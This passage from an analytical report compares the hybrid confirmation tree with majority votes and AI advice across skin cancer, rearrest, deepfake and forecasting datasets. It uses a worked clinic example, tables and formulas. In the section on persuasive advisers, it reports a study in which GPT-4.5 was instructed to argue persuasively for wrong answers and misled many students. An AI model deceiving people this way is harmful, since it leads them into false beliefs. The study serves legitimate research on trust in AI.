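Berger and colleagues tested the HCT on nearly 74,000 judgments that people had made in earlier research without seeing an algorithm's output. They used existing algorithms for the deepfakes and the forecasts, and trained their own for skin cancer and rearrest. The last column shows the HCT's gain over a three-person majority vote, with its 95% interval.

| Task | Cases | People | Algorithm | Gain in percentage points |
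|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, magnified images | 100 | 157 | Image classifier | 10.4 (7.9 to 12.9) |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | Image classifier | 8.5 (5.6 to 11.3) |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Image classifier | 7.9 (3.5 to 12.6) |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | Formula using age and prior crimes | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Time-series model | 10.4 (8.4 to 12.3) |
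| Forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Language model | 4.5 (2.8 to 6.3) |

The researchers simulated HCTs using judgments from people who had not worked in one. For each case, they formed every ordered pair of people who had judged it, which gives 24,492 pairs for an image judged by 157 dermatologists. If the first person agreed with the algorithm, their shared answer became the decision, which required one person. Otherwise, the second person's answer became the decision, which required two people. The researchers simulated majority votes in the same way, using up to 25,000 ordered trios per case.

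The results are averaged over so many combinations that a few lucky pairings can't explain them. But the simulated tie-breakers had judged their cases without knowing that anyone disagreed about them. A real tie-breaker would know, and might take more care or become more cautious. Only the skin cancer sets involve professionals. The others mostly used people recruited online, so we can learn little about judges or parole boards from the rearrest result.

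The HCT outperformed the majority vote in every dataset while using between 28% and 44% fewer human judgments. It even outperformed majority votes of 15 people. That would be surprising if people erred independently, because a majority of 15 dermatologists who are each 70% accurate would then be right 95% of the time. In practice, people tend to be wrong about the same cases, so adding another person improves accuracy less than it would if errors were independent.

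The researchers had set each algorithm's cut-off between "yes" and "no" at the value that made the HCT most accurate, which could have made it look better than it was. To check this, they chose the cut-off on four-fifths of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest, repeating the process 1,000 times with different splits. The differences in accuracy barely changed.

### The algorithm won all six

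In the same six datasets, the algorithm alone was always more accurate than the HCT, even on rearrest, where the algorithm was only slightly more accurate than the people. The HCT therefore never achieved complementarity, although it improved on the average person working alone. If anything, the comparison favored the HCT, because each algorithm used the cut-off that worked best for the HCT.

The HCT departs from the algorithm only when two people outvote it, so what went wrong must lie in those cases. In every dataset, pairs of people who outvoted the algorithm were wrong more often than they were right. In the clinic example, such pairs were right 58% of the time, but that figure assumes that the two dermatologists' errors are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence against the algorithm.

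Earlier papers on the method were more optimistic. *Confirmation trees* reported that it outperformed both the experts and the algorithm at diagnosing skin lesions. *In search for complementarity*, by Berger and colleagues, found that it could outperform the algorithm when the people involved were highly skilled, because they disagreed with the algorithm on cases it got wrong. This finding is compatible with the 2026 results, which average over people of all skill levels. A clinic might do better than those averages, but it would first have to identify its best dermatologists.

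In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), majority voting raised human raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, which was still below the AI's.

As algorithms improve, the HCT will become more accurate but fall further behind the algorithm alone, unless the people improve too. In forecasting, this can happen quickly. The language model in the ForecastBench set was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though it relies on forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. If the clinic's logic carries over, pairing a current system with people recruited online would make its forecasts worse.

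Professional forecasters are a more promising case. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. An HCT has its best chance of outperforming both people and algorithms when the two are about equally good and go wrong on different questions. Across the six datasets, though, the algorithm alone was more accurate than the HCT, so the argument for the HCT there is that it beats other procedures that keep a person in charge.

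### Choosing which mistakes to make

The clinic can also adjust the HCT to suit the kind of mistake it most wants to avoid. The software gives each mole a number between 0 and 1 and classifies it as "malignant" if the number is above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the software flags more moles, so it misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. Some of this change carries over to the HCT.

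At a threshold of 0, the software flags every mole. If the first dermatologist answers "malignant", the case closes, and if the first answers "benign", the second decides. The clinic therefore removes a mole if either dermatologist answers "malignant". At a threshold of 1, the software flags nothing, so the clinic removes a mole only if both dermatologists answer "malignant".

Economists call the first arrangement a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied them as ways for an organisation to choose projects. The organisation can mistakenly accept bad projects or reject good ones, and it has to weigh both mistakes against the cost of more evaluations.

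For the clinic, suppose again that 50 of 100 moles are malignant, that the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, and that the software's are both 80% at its usual threshold. Suppose also that at a lower threshold the software's sensitivity rises to 90% and its specificity falls to 60%. With independent errors, the HCT would perform as follows:

| Software's threshold | Cancers missed | Needless removals | Accuracy | Dermatologists per mole |
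|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flags nothing) | 25.5 | 4.5 | 70% | 1.50 |
| Usual | 8.7 | 8.7 | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| Lower | 6.6 | 12.9 | 80.5% | 1.40 |
| 0 (flags everything) | 4.5 | 25.5 | 70% | 1.50 |

If the clinic moved from the usual threshold to the lower one, it would catch about two more cancers but perform about four more needless removals. Many clinics would accept that, even though accuracy falls. At either extreme of the threshold, the software contributes no information, and the HCT is no more accurate than one dermatologist. No threshold can reduce missed cancers below 4.5, because two dermatologists who both answer "benign" always outvote the software.

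A three-person majority vote has no such setting, which complicates the comparison in the six datasets. In both skin cancer sets, only 20 of the 100 images showed a melanoma, so a threshold chosen for accuracy mostly favours clearing benign moles. If the dermatologists had leaned towards caution, the HCT could have gained its 10 points over the majority vote partly by missing more cancers. But Berger and colleagues also compared the two kinds of mistake separately across all thresholds. In every dataset, there was at least one threshold at which the HCT caught a higher share of true cases than the majority vote and had a lower share of false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come only from trading one kind of mistake for the other.

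The same analysis compared the HCT with the algorithm alone, using a range of thresholds for the algorithm. The HCT allowed a similar choice between false alarms and missed cases, but at a given false alarm rate, the algorithm alone generally caught more of the true cases.

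## What happens when both arrangements are tested on the same cases?

For a clinic that already owns the software, one dermatologist who sees the software's advice is a more realistic alternative to an HCT than a panel of three dermatologists. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compare the HCT with this alternative directly by reanalysing eight earlier experiments in which people judged the same cases with and without an algorithm's advice. The experiments gave them ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people.

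Nobody in those experiments had worked in an HCT, so the researchers simulated one from pairs of people's unaided answers, as they had in the majority-vote comparison. For the advisor arrangement, they only had to count how often people's final answers were right after they received advice.

The HCT was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table gives estimates and 95% intervals from the researchers' statistical model. These estimates differ slightly from the raw gaps.

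| Task | Who judged | Algorithm's accuracy | HCT's gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | People recruited online | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Rearrest | People recruited online | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | Dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | People recruited online | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
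| Skin cancer, 196 images | Dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| True and false headlines | US adults | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Bowel growths | Expert endoscopists | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | People recruited online | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Bowel growths | Less experienced endoscopists | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | People recruited online | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

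Berger and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27) when all cases are pooled. Rearrest predictions make up about half of those cases, so they strongly influence the estimate. If each of the ten datasets counts equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points. The interval includes zero in four of the datasets, but all ten results point in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance.

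The HCT also did better against the algorithm alone than it had in the six datasets of the majority-vote comparison, where it was always less accurate than the algorithm. When advised people were less accurate than the algorithm, the HCT narrowed the gap, and when they were more accurate, it beat the algorithm by a wider margin than they did.

### Who gives way when the answers differ

Both arrangements normally give the same answer when the person and the algorithm initially agree. Their results differ because of the cases where the two disagree, which were about a third of the total. In roughly 21 of every 100 cases, the algorithm was right and the person was wrong, and in 13 the reverse was true.

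When the algorithm was right, advised people switched to its answer 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the algorithm was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers chose the correct human answer 47% of the time. Overall, out of 34 disagreements, advised people ended up right on about 17.5 and tie-breakers on about 21.

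Advised people were much better at resisting bad advice, but mainly because they resisted advice in general. They switched in 34% of the cases where they should have and in 20% of the cases where they shouldn't have.

The tie-breakers are usually right, but here they scored 47%, worse than a coin toss, probably because cases that fool an algorithm tend to fool people too. The first person happened to get these cases right, but the second was drawn from the same pool and often made the same mistake as the algorithm.

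*Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, which covers only melanoma, attributes the HCT's advantage to advised people copying the algorithm's mistakes. The ten datasets show the opposite pattern, with the HCT 11.9 percentage points less accurate than advised people when the algorithm was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate when it was right. The HCT was more accurate overall because the algorithms were right 77% of the time. If those averages held everywhere, it would lose its advantage with an algorithm that was right less than about 53% of the time, so a clinic shouldn't adopt an HCT as protection against an inaccurate algorithm.

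The switching rates are less reliable than the accuracy results. In four datasets, the researchers had to infer how many people switched by comparing advised and unaided groups. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the algorithm, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero even though there was no disagreement to resolve, which lowers the 34% estimate.

The 80% figure may give people too much credit. In the endoscopy and headline datasets, the researchers counted the algorithm's unsure answers as wrong, and people need little skill to disregard an unsure answer. ChatGPT 3.5, which supplied the advice on headlines, gave unsure answers for 65% of the true ones. This problem doesn't affect the count of correct final answers from people who received advice.

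### Two ways to be bad at taking advice

People can fail to benefit from advice because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they reject too much of both. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well someone detects a faint signal from how readily they report one. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect advice that they accept, counting only cases where they first disagreed with the algorithm. The model turns these rates into two quantities:

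d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is zero for people who accept good and bad advice equally often. Response bias, c, is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it. With a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. People with these scores are reluctant to take advice and not very good at judging it.

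The same two rates give the accuracy of the advisor arrangement:

Advisor accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pA·HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the algorithm are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer the algorithm agrees with.

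At the mole clinic, where dermatologists are 70% accurate and the software 80%, this gives advised dermatologists an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%. The HCT reaches 82.6% if errors are independent. To match it without accepting any more bad advice, advised dermatologists would need a hit rate of about 64%, nearly double the 34% in the data. If they rejected all bad advice but kept the 34% hit rate, they would reach only 78.2%.

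Most of the shortfall comes from the dermatologists' reluctance to accept advice. If they were as willing to accept it as would be best for them, but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, they would accept about 93% of the correct advice and 85% of the incorrect advice. They would then be right on 80.4% of moles, barely better than if they always followed the software's advice. To match the HCT, they would also have to roughly double their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, to a d′ of about 0.9.

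The clinic's numbers exaggerate the HCT's lead, though, because they set a tie-breaker's accuracy at 70% whether or not the software is right. If we use the 71% and 47% from the ten datasets instead and keep everything else the same, the HCT's accuracy falls to 79.6%. That puts it slightly behind the software and about 4 points ahead of advice, which is close to the pooled result.

Which arrangement is best depends on how accurate the people and the algorithm are. When the algorithm is far more accurate than the people, accepting nearly all of its advice beats the HCT even if people can't tell good advice from bad, because the HCT still relies on a weak tie-breaker. When both are very accurate, the tie-breaker is hard to beat. On the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the algorithm 84%, advised people could have matched the HCT only by getting much better at telling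 good advice from bad.

The model picked the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons, including the tests below of explained advice and different skill levels. But the researchers estimated the hit rates, false-alarm rates and accuracies from the same datasets whose results they then predicted, so the model describes these experiments well but hasn't yet predicted the results of a new one.

It also doesn't explain the reluctance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the cause in an online experiment. The 1,501 participants judged whether statements were true while seeing a probability from GPT-4o. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3%. Participants improved on GPT-4o when it was unsure, but they would have done better to follow it when it was confident.

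Using a second round of the experiment, the researchers estimated that people gave GPT-4o's assessments roughly the right weight but trusted their own information far too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI.

Professionals may be reluctant for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. According to the fact-checking paper, the radiologists were not overconfident in their own readings. If amateurs and professionals generally differ in this way, showing people their own error rates might help amateurs take advice but do little for professionals such as dermatologists.

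### Explained advice

Explanations could fix the discrimination problem by letting people see when the algorithm's reasoning is bad. Berger and colleagues tested this on four of the datasets, which had 16 conditions with some form of explanation and another 50,390 judgments. They counted the HCT as better in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three.

That count overstates the HCT's advantage. In three of its 11 wins, people judging hotel reviews saw highlighted words or similar reviews but never the algorithm's answer, so they weren't getting advice in the usual sense. These were also the HCT's largest wins. Only one of the other eight has an interval that excludes zero. In that one, dermatologists looked for melanoma, and the HCT beat explained advice by about 3 points. Explanations had not made the dermatologists any more accurate than plain advice had.

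All three losses were also on hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance and made poor tie-breakers. The HCT lost by 6 points when people saw the algorithm's answer with a one-sentence statement of its accuracy, but it had won by 6.6 with plain advice on the same reviews. Adding that sentence therefore seems to have shifted the comparison by more than 12 points. It gave people a good reason to accept more advice from an algorithm that was right 87% of the time, although it explained nothing about any particular review.

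Extra information can also increase people's trust in an AI without good reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people judging used-car prices could see whether the parts of an AI that handled different kinds of data agreed. Participants found agreement reassuring, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed. They had no feedback from which to learn that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. In the terms of the model, a cue like this changes response bias but not discrimination.

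### Weak and strong judges

Berger and colleagues checked whether advice is the better choice for some people, such as beginners. They took the five experiments that recorded the same people with and without advice and divided the participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. All three groups did better with advice than alone, and better still in an HCT. The HCT's lead over advice was 8 points when the first person came from the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest.

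Those figures average over all possible tie-breakers, but the tie-breaker's skill matters a great deal. When the first person was weak, the HCT beat advice by 17 points with a strong tie-breaker and lost by about 1 point with a weak one. When the first person was strong, it won by 5.6 points with a strong tie-breaker and lost by 2.9 with a weak one. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties.

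This is sensible advice, but the 17 points are probably too high. The researchers appear to have ranked people by the same unaided answers that they then used in the simulated HCTs, and many participants had judged few cases. Each dermatologist judged about 14 lesions in one skin cancer experiment, and each person judged about 10 videos in the deepfake experiment. Someone who was lucky on 10 videos would rank as a strong judge, and the same lucky answers would then make them look like an excellent tie-breaker. A clinic couldn't benefit from this luck, because it has to choose its tie-breakers before they judge the cases.

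Each endoscopist judged 504 videos, so their rankings are more reliable. Among endoscopists, the HCT's average lead over advice ranged from about half a point to 4 points, depending on the first person's skill and experience.

### More persuasive advisers

The algorithms in the ten datasets are old. One was a simple word-counting classifier for hotel reviews, another was a regression formula for rearrest, and the only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5. Current models are more accurate and can produce arguments, and both differences matter here.

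Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much arguing adds to an AI's influence. They had GPT-4.5 argue for wrong answers to questions that students had answered correctly and very confidently. A one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded 17% of the students, close to the false-alarm rate in the ten datasets, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

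In two other experiments, the researchers looked at each student's first conversation, before the model had any track record. When the student and the model disagreed, students adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was correct and 57% when it was wrong. If the clinic's advised dermatologists adopted the model's answers at those rates, they would be right on 82.2% of moles, nearly the same as the HCT, because they would accept much more of the correct advice.

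However, they would need to keep some ability to recognise the truth. On the questions where students felt least sure, the model in the first experiment persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. At those rates, the clinic would end up at about 77%. The rates may not carry over to doctors using an ordinary assistant, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and the participants were undergraduates answering puzzles in physics, logic and probability.

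The share of good advice a person accepts may also change over time. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the session went on, apparently because checking each recommendation against their own view was tiring. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some of the decisions. An experiment with 20 cases may therefore overstate how much good advice a specialist will accept by the 200th case.

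A more accurate AI should narrow the gap between the two arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues used people's responses to GPT-4o's probabilities to predict that people advised by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search, would judge 83.0% of the statements correctly. The model alone judged 86.4% correctly, and unaided people 68.9%. From these figures, the HCT formula gives about 84.5%, 1.5 points more than advice. The same calculation with GPT-4o puts the HCT nearly 5 points ahead.

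Both HCT figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, but the researchers found a weak positive correlation between people's assessments and GPT-4o's, so HCT's real leads would probably be smaller. With the newer model, both arrangements would be less accurate than the model alone.

### Giving both arrangements a second person

An HCT takes more human work than advice. In the ten datasets, it needed a second person for 20% to 49% of cases, while an advised person works alone. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra work and argue that better decisions may be worth it. But because only the HCT gets this extra help, we can't tell from the comparison whether it does better because the first person doesn't see the advice or because a second person is involved.

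Suppose the clinic gives the advisor arrangement a second person too. The first dermatologist sees the software's answer and may switch to it. If the dermatologist and the software still disagree, a second dermatologist, who has seen neither answer, decides. Berger and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so the figures below are calculated from the clinic's accuracies, the 34% hit rate and the 20% false-alarm rate.

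| Arrangement | Accuracy | Dermatologists per mole |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, one dermatologist | 75.4% | 1.00 |
| HCT | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| Advice, then a second dermatologist if they still disagree | 83.1% | 1.27 |

The first dermatologist and the software give the same correct answer on 56 of 100 moles and different answers on 38. After seeing the advice, the dermatologist switches to the software's answer on about 11 of the 38, correctly on 8.2 and incorrectly on 2.8. The other 27 go to the second dermatologist, who gets about 19 right. The total is 83.1 correct answers, half a point more than the HCT, with 11 fewer second readings.

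The half-point comes from the 11 moles on which the first dermatologist switches to the software's answer. The software is right on 74% of them, while the tie-breaker an HCT would have used is right 70% of the time. This slim margin would disappear if dermatologists accepted 25% of wrong advice instead of 20%. With the more realistic tie-breakers, who are right 71% of the time when the software is right and 47% when it is wrong, advice plus a second dermatologist still scores higher than the HCT, at 80.7% against 79.6%.

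A difference of a point or less could easily go the other way in practice, so it doesn't show that advice is better. It matters more that the HCT's 7.2-point lead over a single advised dermatologist disappears once both arrangements can call on a second person. On these numbers, the HCT's advantage comes from asking somebody new to settle disagreements, and hiding the software's answer from the first dermatologist adds little or nothing to accuracy.

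The calculation assumes that the two dermatologists are equally skilled and that the second is as accurate on the 27 remaining disagreements as on any others. Those 27 may be unusual, because the first dermatologist felt sure enough to keep a diagnosis that the software disagreed with. The calculation also counts only the people involved, not the time spent reading a recommendation and reconsidering a diagnosis.

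The riskiest assumption is that the first dermatologist would switch at the same rates as people in the experiments. Those people made the final decision even when they rejected the advice. At this clinic, rejecting it would bring in a colleague, and a busy dermatologist could avoid that by agreeing with the software. Others might keep their own diagnosis more often, knowing that a colleague will catch their mistakes.

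Only a trial could measure that effect, but researchers could test the rest with existing data. Five of the experiments recorded the same people's answers with and without advice, so researchers could use another participant's unaided answer to settle each disagreement that remained after advice.

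## Which mistakes does each arrangement make?

Per 100 moles, an advised dermatologist at the clinic makes 24.6 mistakes and the HCT makes 17.4, mostly of different kinds. Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight reliance patterns, each written as three digits that record whether the person's unaided judgment, the algorithm's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a case marked 010, only the algorithm was right.

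The table counts each arrangement's mistakes in the clinic. It assumes that errors are independent, that tie-breakers are right 70% of the time, and that when advice differs from the dermatologists' own judgment, they accept 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice.

| Pattern | What happened | Advice | HCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, decision right | 56 | 56 |
| 011 | Only the software right, and its answer stood | 8.2 | 16.8 |
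| 101 | Only the first dermatologist right, and that answer stood | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| 010 | Only the software right, but people overruled it | 15.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | Only the first dermatologist right, but the software's answer stood | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 000 | Both wrong, decision wrong | 6 | 6 |
| 001 | Both wrong, decision right | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | Both right, decision wrong | 0 | 0 |

Both arrangements make the same 6 shared errors, because nobody looks again once the dermatologist and the software agree.

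The other mistakes happen when a dermatologist and the software disagree. The advised dermatologist makes 18.6 such mistakes, and in 15.8 of them keeps a wrong answer after the software has displayed the right one. In the HCT, the two dermatologists outvote the software on 7.2 moles where it is right, and on another 4.2 the tie-breaker rejects the first dermatologist's correct answer.

The figure of 4.2 is probably too low. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the algorithm was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. With similar tie-breakers, the HCT would wrongly side with the software on 7.4 moles and wrongly overrule it on 7.0. Patients whose first dermatologist was right would then be safer under the advisor arrangement, which loses only 2.8 of those correct answers, while patients whose first dermatologist was wrong would be much safer under the HCT.

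The two arrangements also differ in their balance of missed cases and false alarms. Berger and colleagues found that the HCT missed fewer true cases than advised people did in all ten datasets, but raised fewer false alarms in only five. That balance suits a cancer clinic better than a court predicting rearrest, though it also depends on how the algorithm's threshold is set.

Advice can shift the balance the other way. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical trainees looked for lung cancer in 30 CT scans, half of them malignant. Trainees who had AI advice while they worked made fewer mistakes overall but missed more cancers. Their accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 67.8% for those without advice, but their sensitivity was about 71%, compared with 79%. These figures imply that their specificity was about 80%, compared with 57%.

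### Disagreements settled the right way

Most combination rules keep an answer on which the person and the algorithm agree, which rules out patterns 001 and 110. Campagner and colleagues prove that any such rule outperforms both the person and the algorithm exactly when two conditions hold. The first, Human Correction, is that people who overrule the algorithm are right more often than not, so 101 must outnumber 010. The second is that when the decision sides with the algorithm against the person, the algorithm is right more often than not, so 011 must outnumber 100.

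The proof is little more than subtracting the moles lost from the moles gained. The combination gains the moles in pattern 101 and loses those in pattern 010 compared with the software alone. It gains those in 011 and loses those in 100 compared with the unaided dermatologist. At the clinic, the HCT gains more than it loses in both comparisons. Advice does so compared with the dermatologist, with 8.2 gained and 2.8 lost, but not compared with the software, with 11.2 gained and 15.8 lost.

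A more general version covers people who sometimes abandon an agreed answer. Both margins must then exceed the net damage this causes, which is 110 minus 001.

The theorem is an accounting identity, so it can't predict whether a new system will work, but a clinic with records of the outcomes can use it to work out which cases to count. Campagner and colleagues counted these cases for seven studies in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's advice and answered again. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, cover only cases where the clinician's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, or the reverse.

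| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with advice | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflammation, small-bowel images | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal fractures, X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
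| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

Only the last three showed complementarity, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. The result for bowel growths, which comes from the endoscopy experiment, is doubtful because it is nearly a tie unless every "uncertain" answer from the software counts as an error.

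In the colitis study, more than half of the 1.6-point gain over unaided clinicians came from cases where the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first. Clinicians abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right one only 15 times. An HCT could not have made those 52 corrections, because it closes the case as soon as the two agree.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to what they call the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong algorithm leads people to stop correcting its errors. In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who did not reliably identify the cases where it was wrong.

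Their counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. They accepted wrong advice 169 times and rejected correct advice 1,339 times, so they seem to have overruled the AI too often. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is right in a larger share of disagreements, so people who overrule it as often as they would a less accurate one do more harm. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving the same clinicians AIs of different accuracy. The seven studies covered separate tasks, and five used a simulated AI whose mistakes may not have resembled those of real software.

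The small-bowel study shows how narrow a failure can be. Clinicians who overruled the AI were right 336 times and wrong 350 times.

### When the person and the algorithm err together

So far the clinic's numbers have assumed independent errors. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues measure departures from independence with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two judges agree (p_o) with how often they would agree by chance (p_e):

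κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

At the clinic, given their accuracies, the dermatologist and the software would agree on 62 moles in 100 if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 at that level of agreement and would be 1 if they always agreed. This holds only if "agree by chance" takes their accuracies into account. Computing kappa in the usual way, from the words "malignant" and "benign", would give 0.24 even with independent errors, because two judges who are both usually right will often give the same answer.

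To see what correlation does to the HCT, Berger and colleagues use an opinion-leader model. The first dermatologist is the leader. The software copies the leader's answer with probability α, and otherwise answers independently with accuracy p′, which is set so that its overall accuracy stays the same:

pA = α·pH + (1 − α)·p′

κ = 2α·pH(1 − pH) / [pH(1 − pA) + (1 − pH)·pA]

No real software would be copying anyone. The copying is a mathematical device for making errors overlap by a chosen amount.

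Suppose the clinic's shared errors double from 6 to 12, with the dermatologists still at 70% and the software at 80%. In the model, α is about 0.29, p′ is 0.84 and kappa is about 0.32. The first dermatologist and the software agree on 74 moles, so the clinic needs 26 tie-breaks instead of 38. The agreed answers are wrong 16% of the time, up from 10%, but the change would look like progress to the clinic's manager because there are fewer disputes and costs are lower.

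The effect on overall accuracy depends on what one assumes about the tie-breaker.

| Assumption | Shared errors | First dermatologist wrongly overruled | Software wrongly overruled | HCT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 82.6% |
| Shared errors doubled, tie-breaker still right on 70% of disputes | 12 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 80.2% |
| Shared errors doubled, tie-breaker struggles with the moles that fool the software | 12 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 79.1% |
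| Shared errors doubled, tie-breaker tends to repeat the first dermatologist's errors | 12 | 1.4 | 10.8 | 75.8% |

In the third row, every dermatologist is right on 40% of the moles the software misjudges and 77.5% of the rest. In the fourth, the two dermatologists are both wrong on 18 moles in 100, twice as many as if their errors were independent. An advised dermatologist with the same acceptance rates as before would be right on 74.5% of moles in all three cases where shared errors are doubled. The HCT's lead over advice shrinks from 7.2 points to between 1.3 and 5.7, and its lead over the software nearly disappears or becomes a deficit.

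High correlation removes complementarity because the HCT can improve on the software only where the software is wrong and the first dermatologist is right. There are 14 such moles if the two make errors independently, and 8 if they share twice as many errors. There would be none if the dermatologist also misjudged all 20 moles that the software gets wrong. Kappa would then be about 0.74, the highest possible at these accuracies, and even a perfect tie-breaker could only make the HCT as accurate as the software.

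The third row comes much closer than the fourth to the 47% and 71% observed in the ten datasets, which suggests that the main problem is hard cases that everyone gets wrong. The fourth row follows the opinion-leader model most closely, since the tie-breaker also copies the first dermatologist. But that model implies that tie-breakers do best when the first person was right, and the ten datasets show the opposite.

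In five of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, people's decisions were more similar to other people's than to the algorithm's. The median gap in kappa ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for one of the forecasting sets. This difference in similarity helps explain why replacing the second voter with an algorithm improved on a majority vote. Given the measured correlations, the model also correctly predicts that the HCT beats the majority vote but loses to the algorithm in all six datasets. The paper's description of its method doesn't specify whether it computed these kappas from the answers themselves or from whether they were right, so some of the measured similarity may just reflect accuracy.

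*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a simpler measure, which divides the observed rate at which all the judges get the same case wrong by the rate expected from their separate error rates. In the doubled example, the ratio is 2. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports ratios of this kind for groups of three people. All three were wrong 2.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent when they judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events, and 39 times as often when they labelled images. The last ratio is probably so high because people seldom mislabel an image, so a few confusing images account for nearly all the joint failures.

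The same analysis found that the rate at which all three readers fail fell roughly in proportion to a single reader's error rate. Halving each reader's error rate would therefore only about halve the rate of joint failures, whereas it would cut that rate to an eighth if errors were independent.

Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The teams may not have been assigned at random, but the result supports hiding the first dermatologist's answer from the tie-breaker.

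There is less evidence on whether images that are hard for dermatologists are also hard for software. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked at 155 skin images that two dermatologists both misjudged. Two models failed together on these images more often than usual, but they also succeeded together more often, and nobody has explained why.

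### Why no fixed rule is safe

One might hope to avoid all this by combining probabilities instead of bare answers. The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out any guarantee that this will work, even with calibrated judges. Here is a case built to show how a sensible rule can fail. Out of 100 moles:

- The dermatologist and the software both say 80% on 40 moles, and all 40 are malignant.
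- They both say 30% on another 40, of which 15 are malignant.
- On the last 20, one says 80% and the other says 30%, with each giving the higher figure half the time. All 20 are benign.

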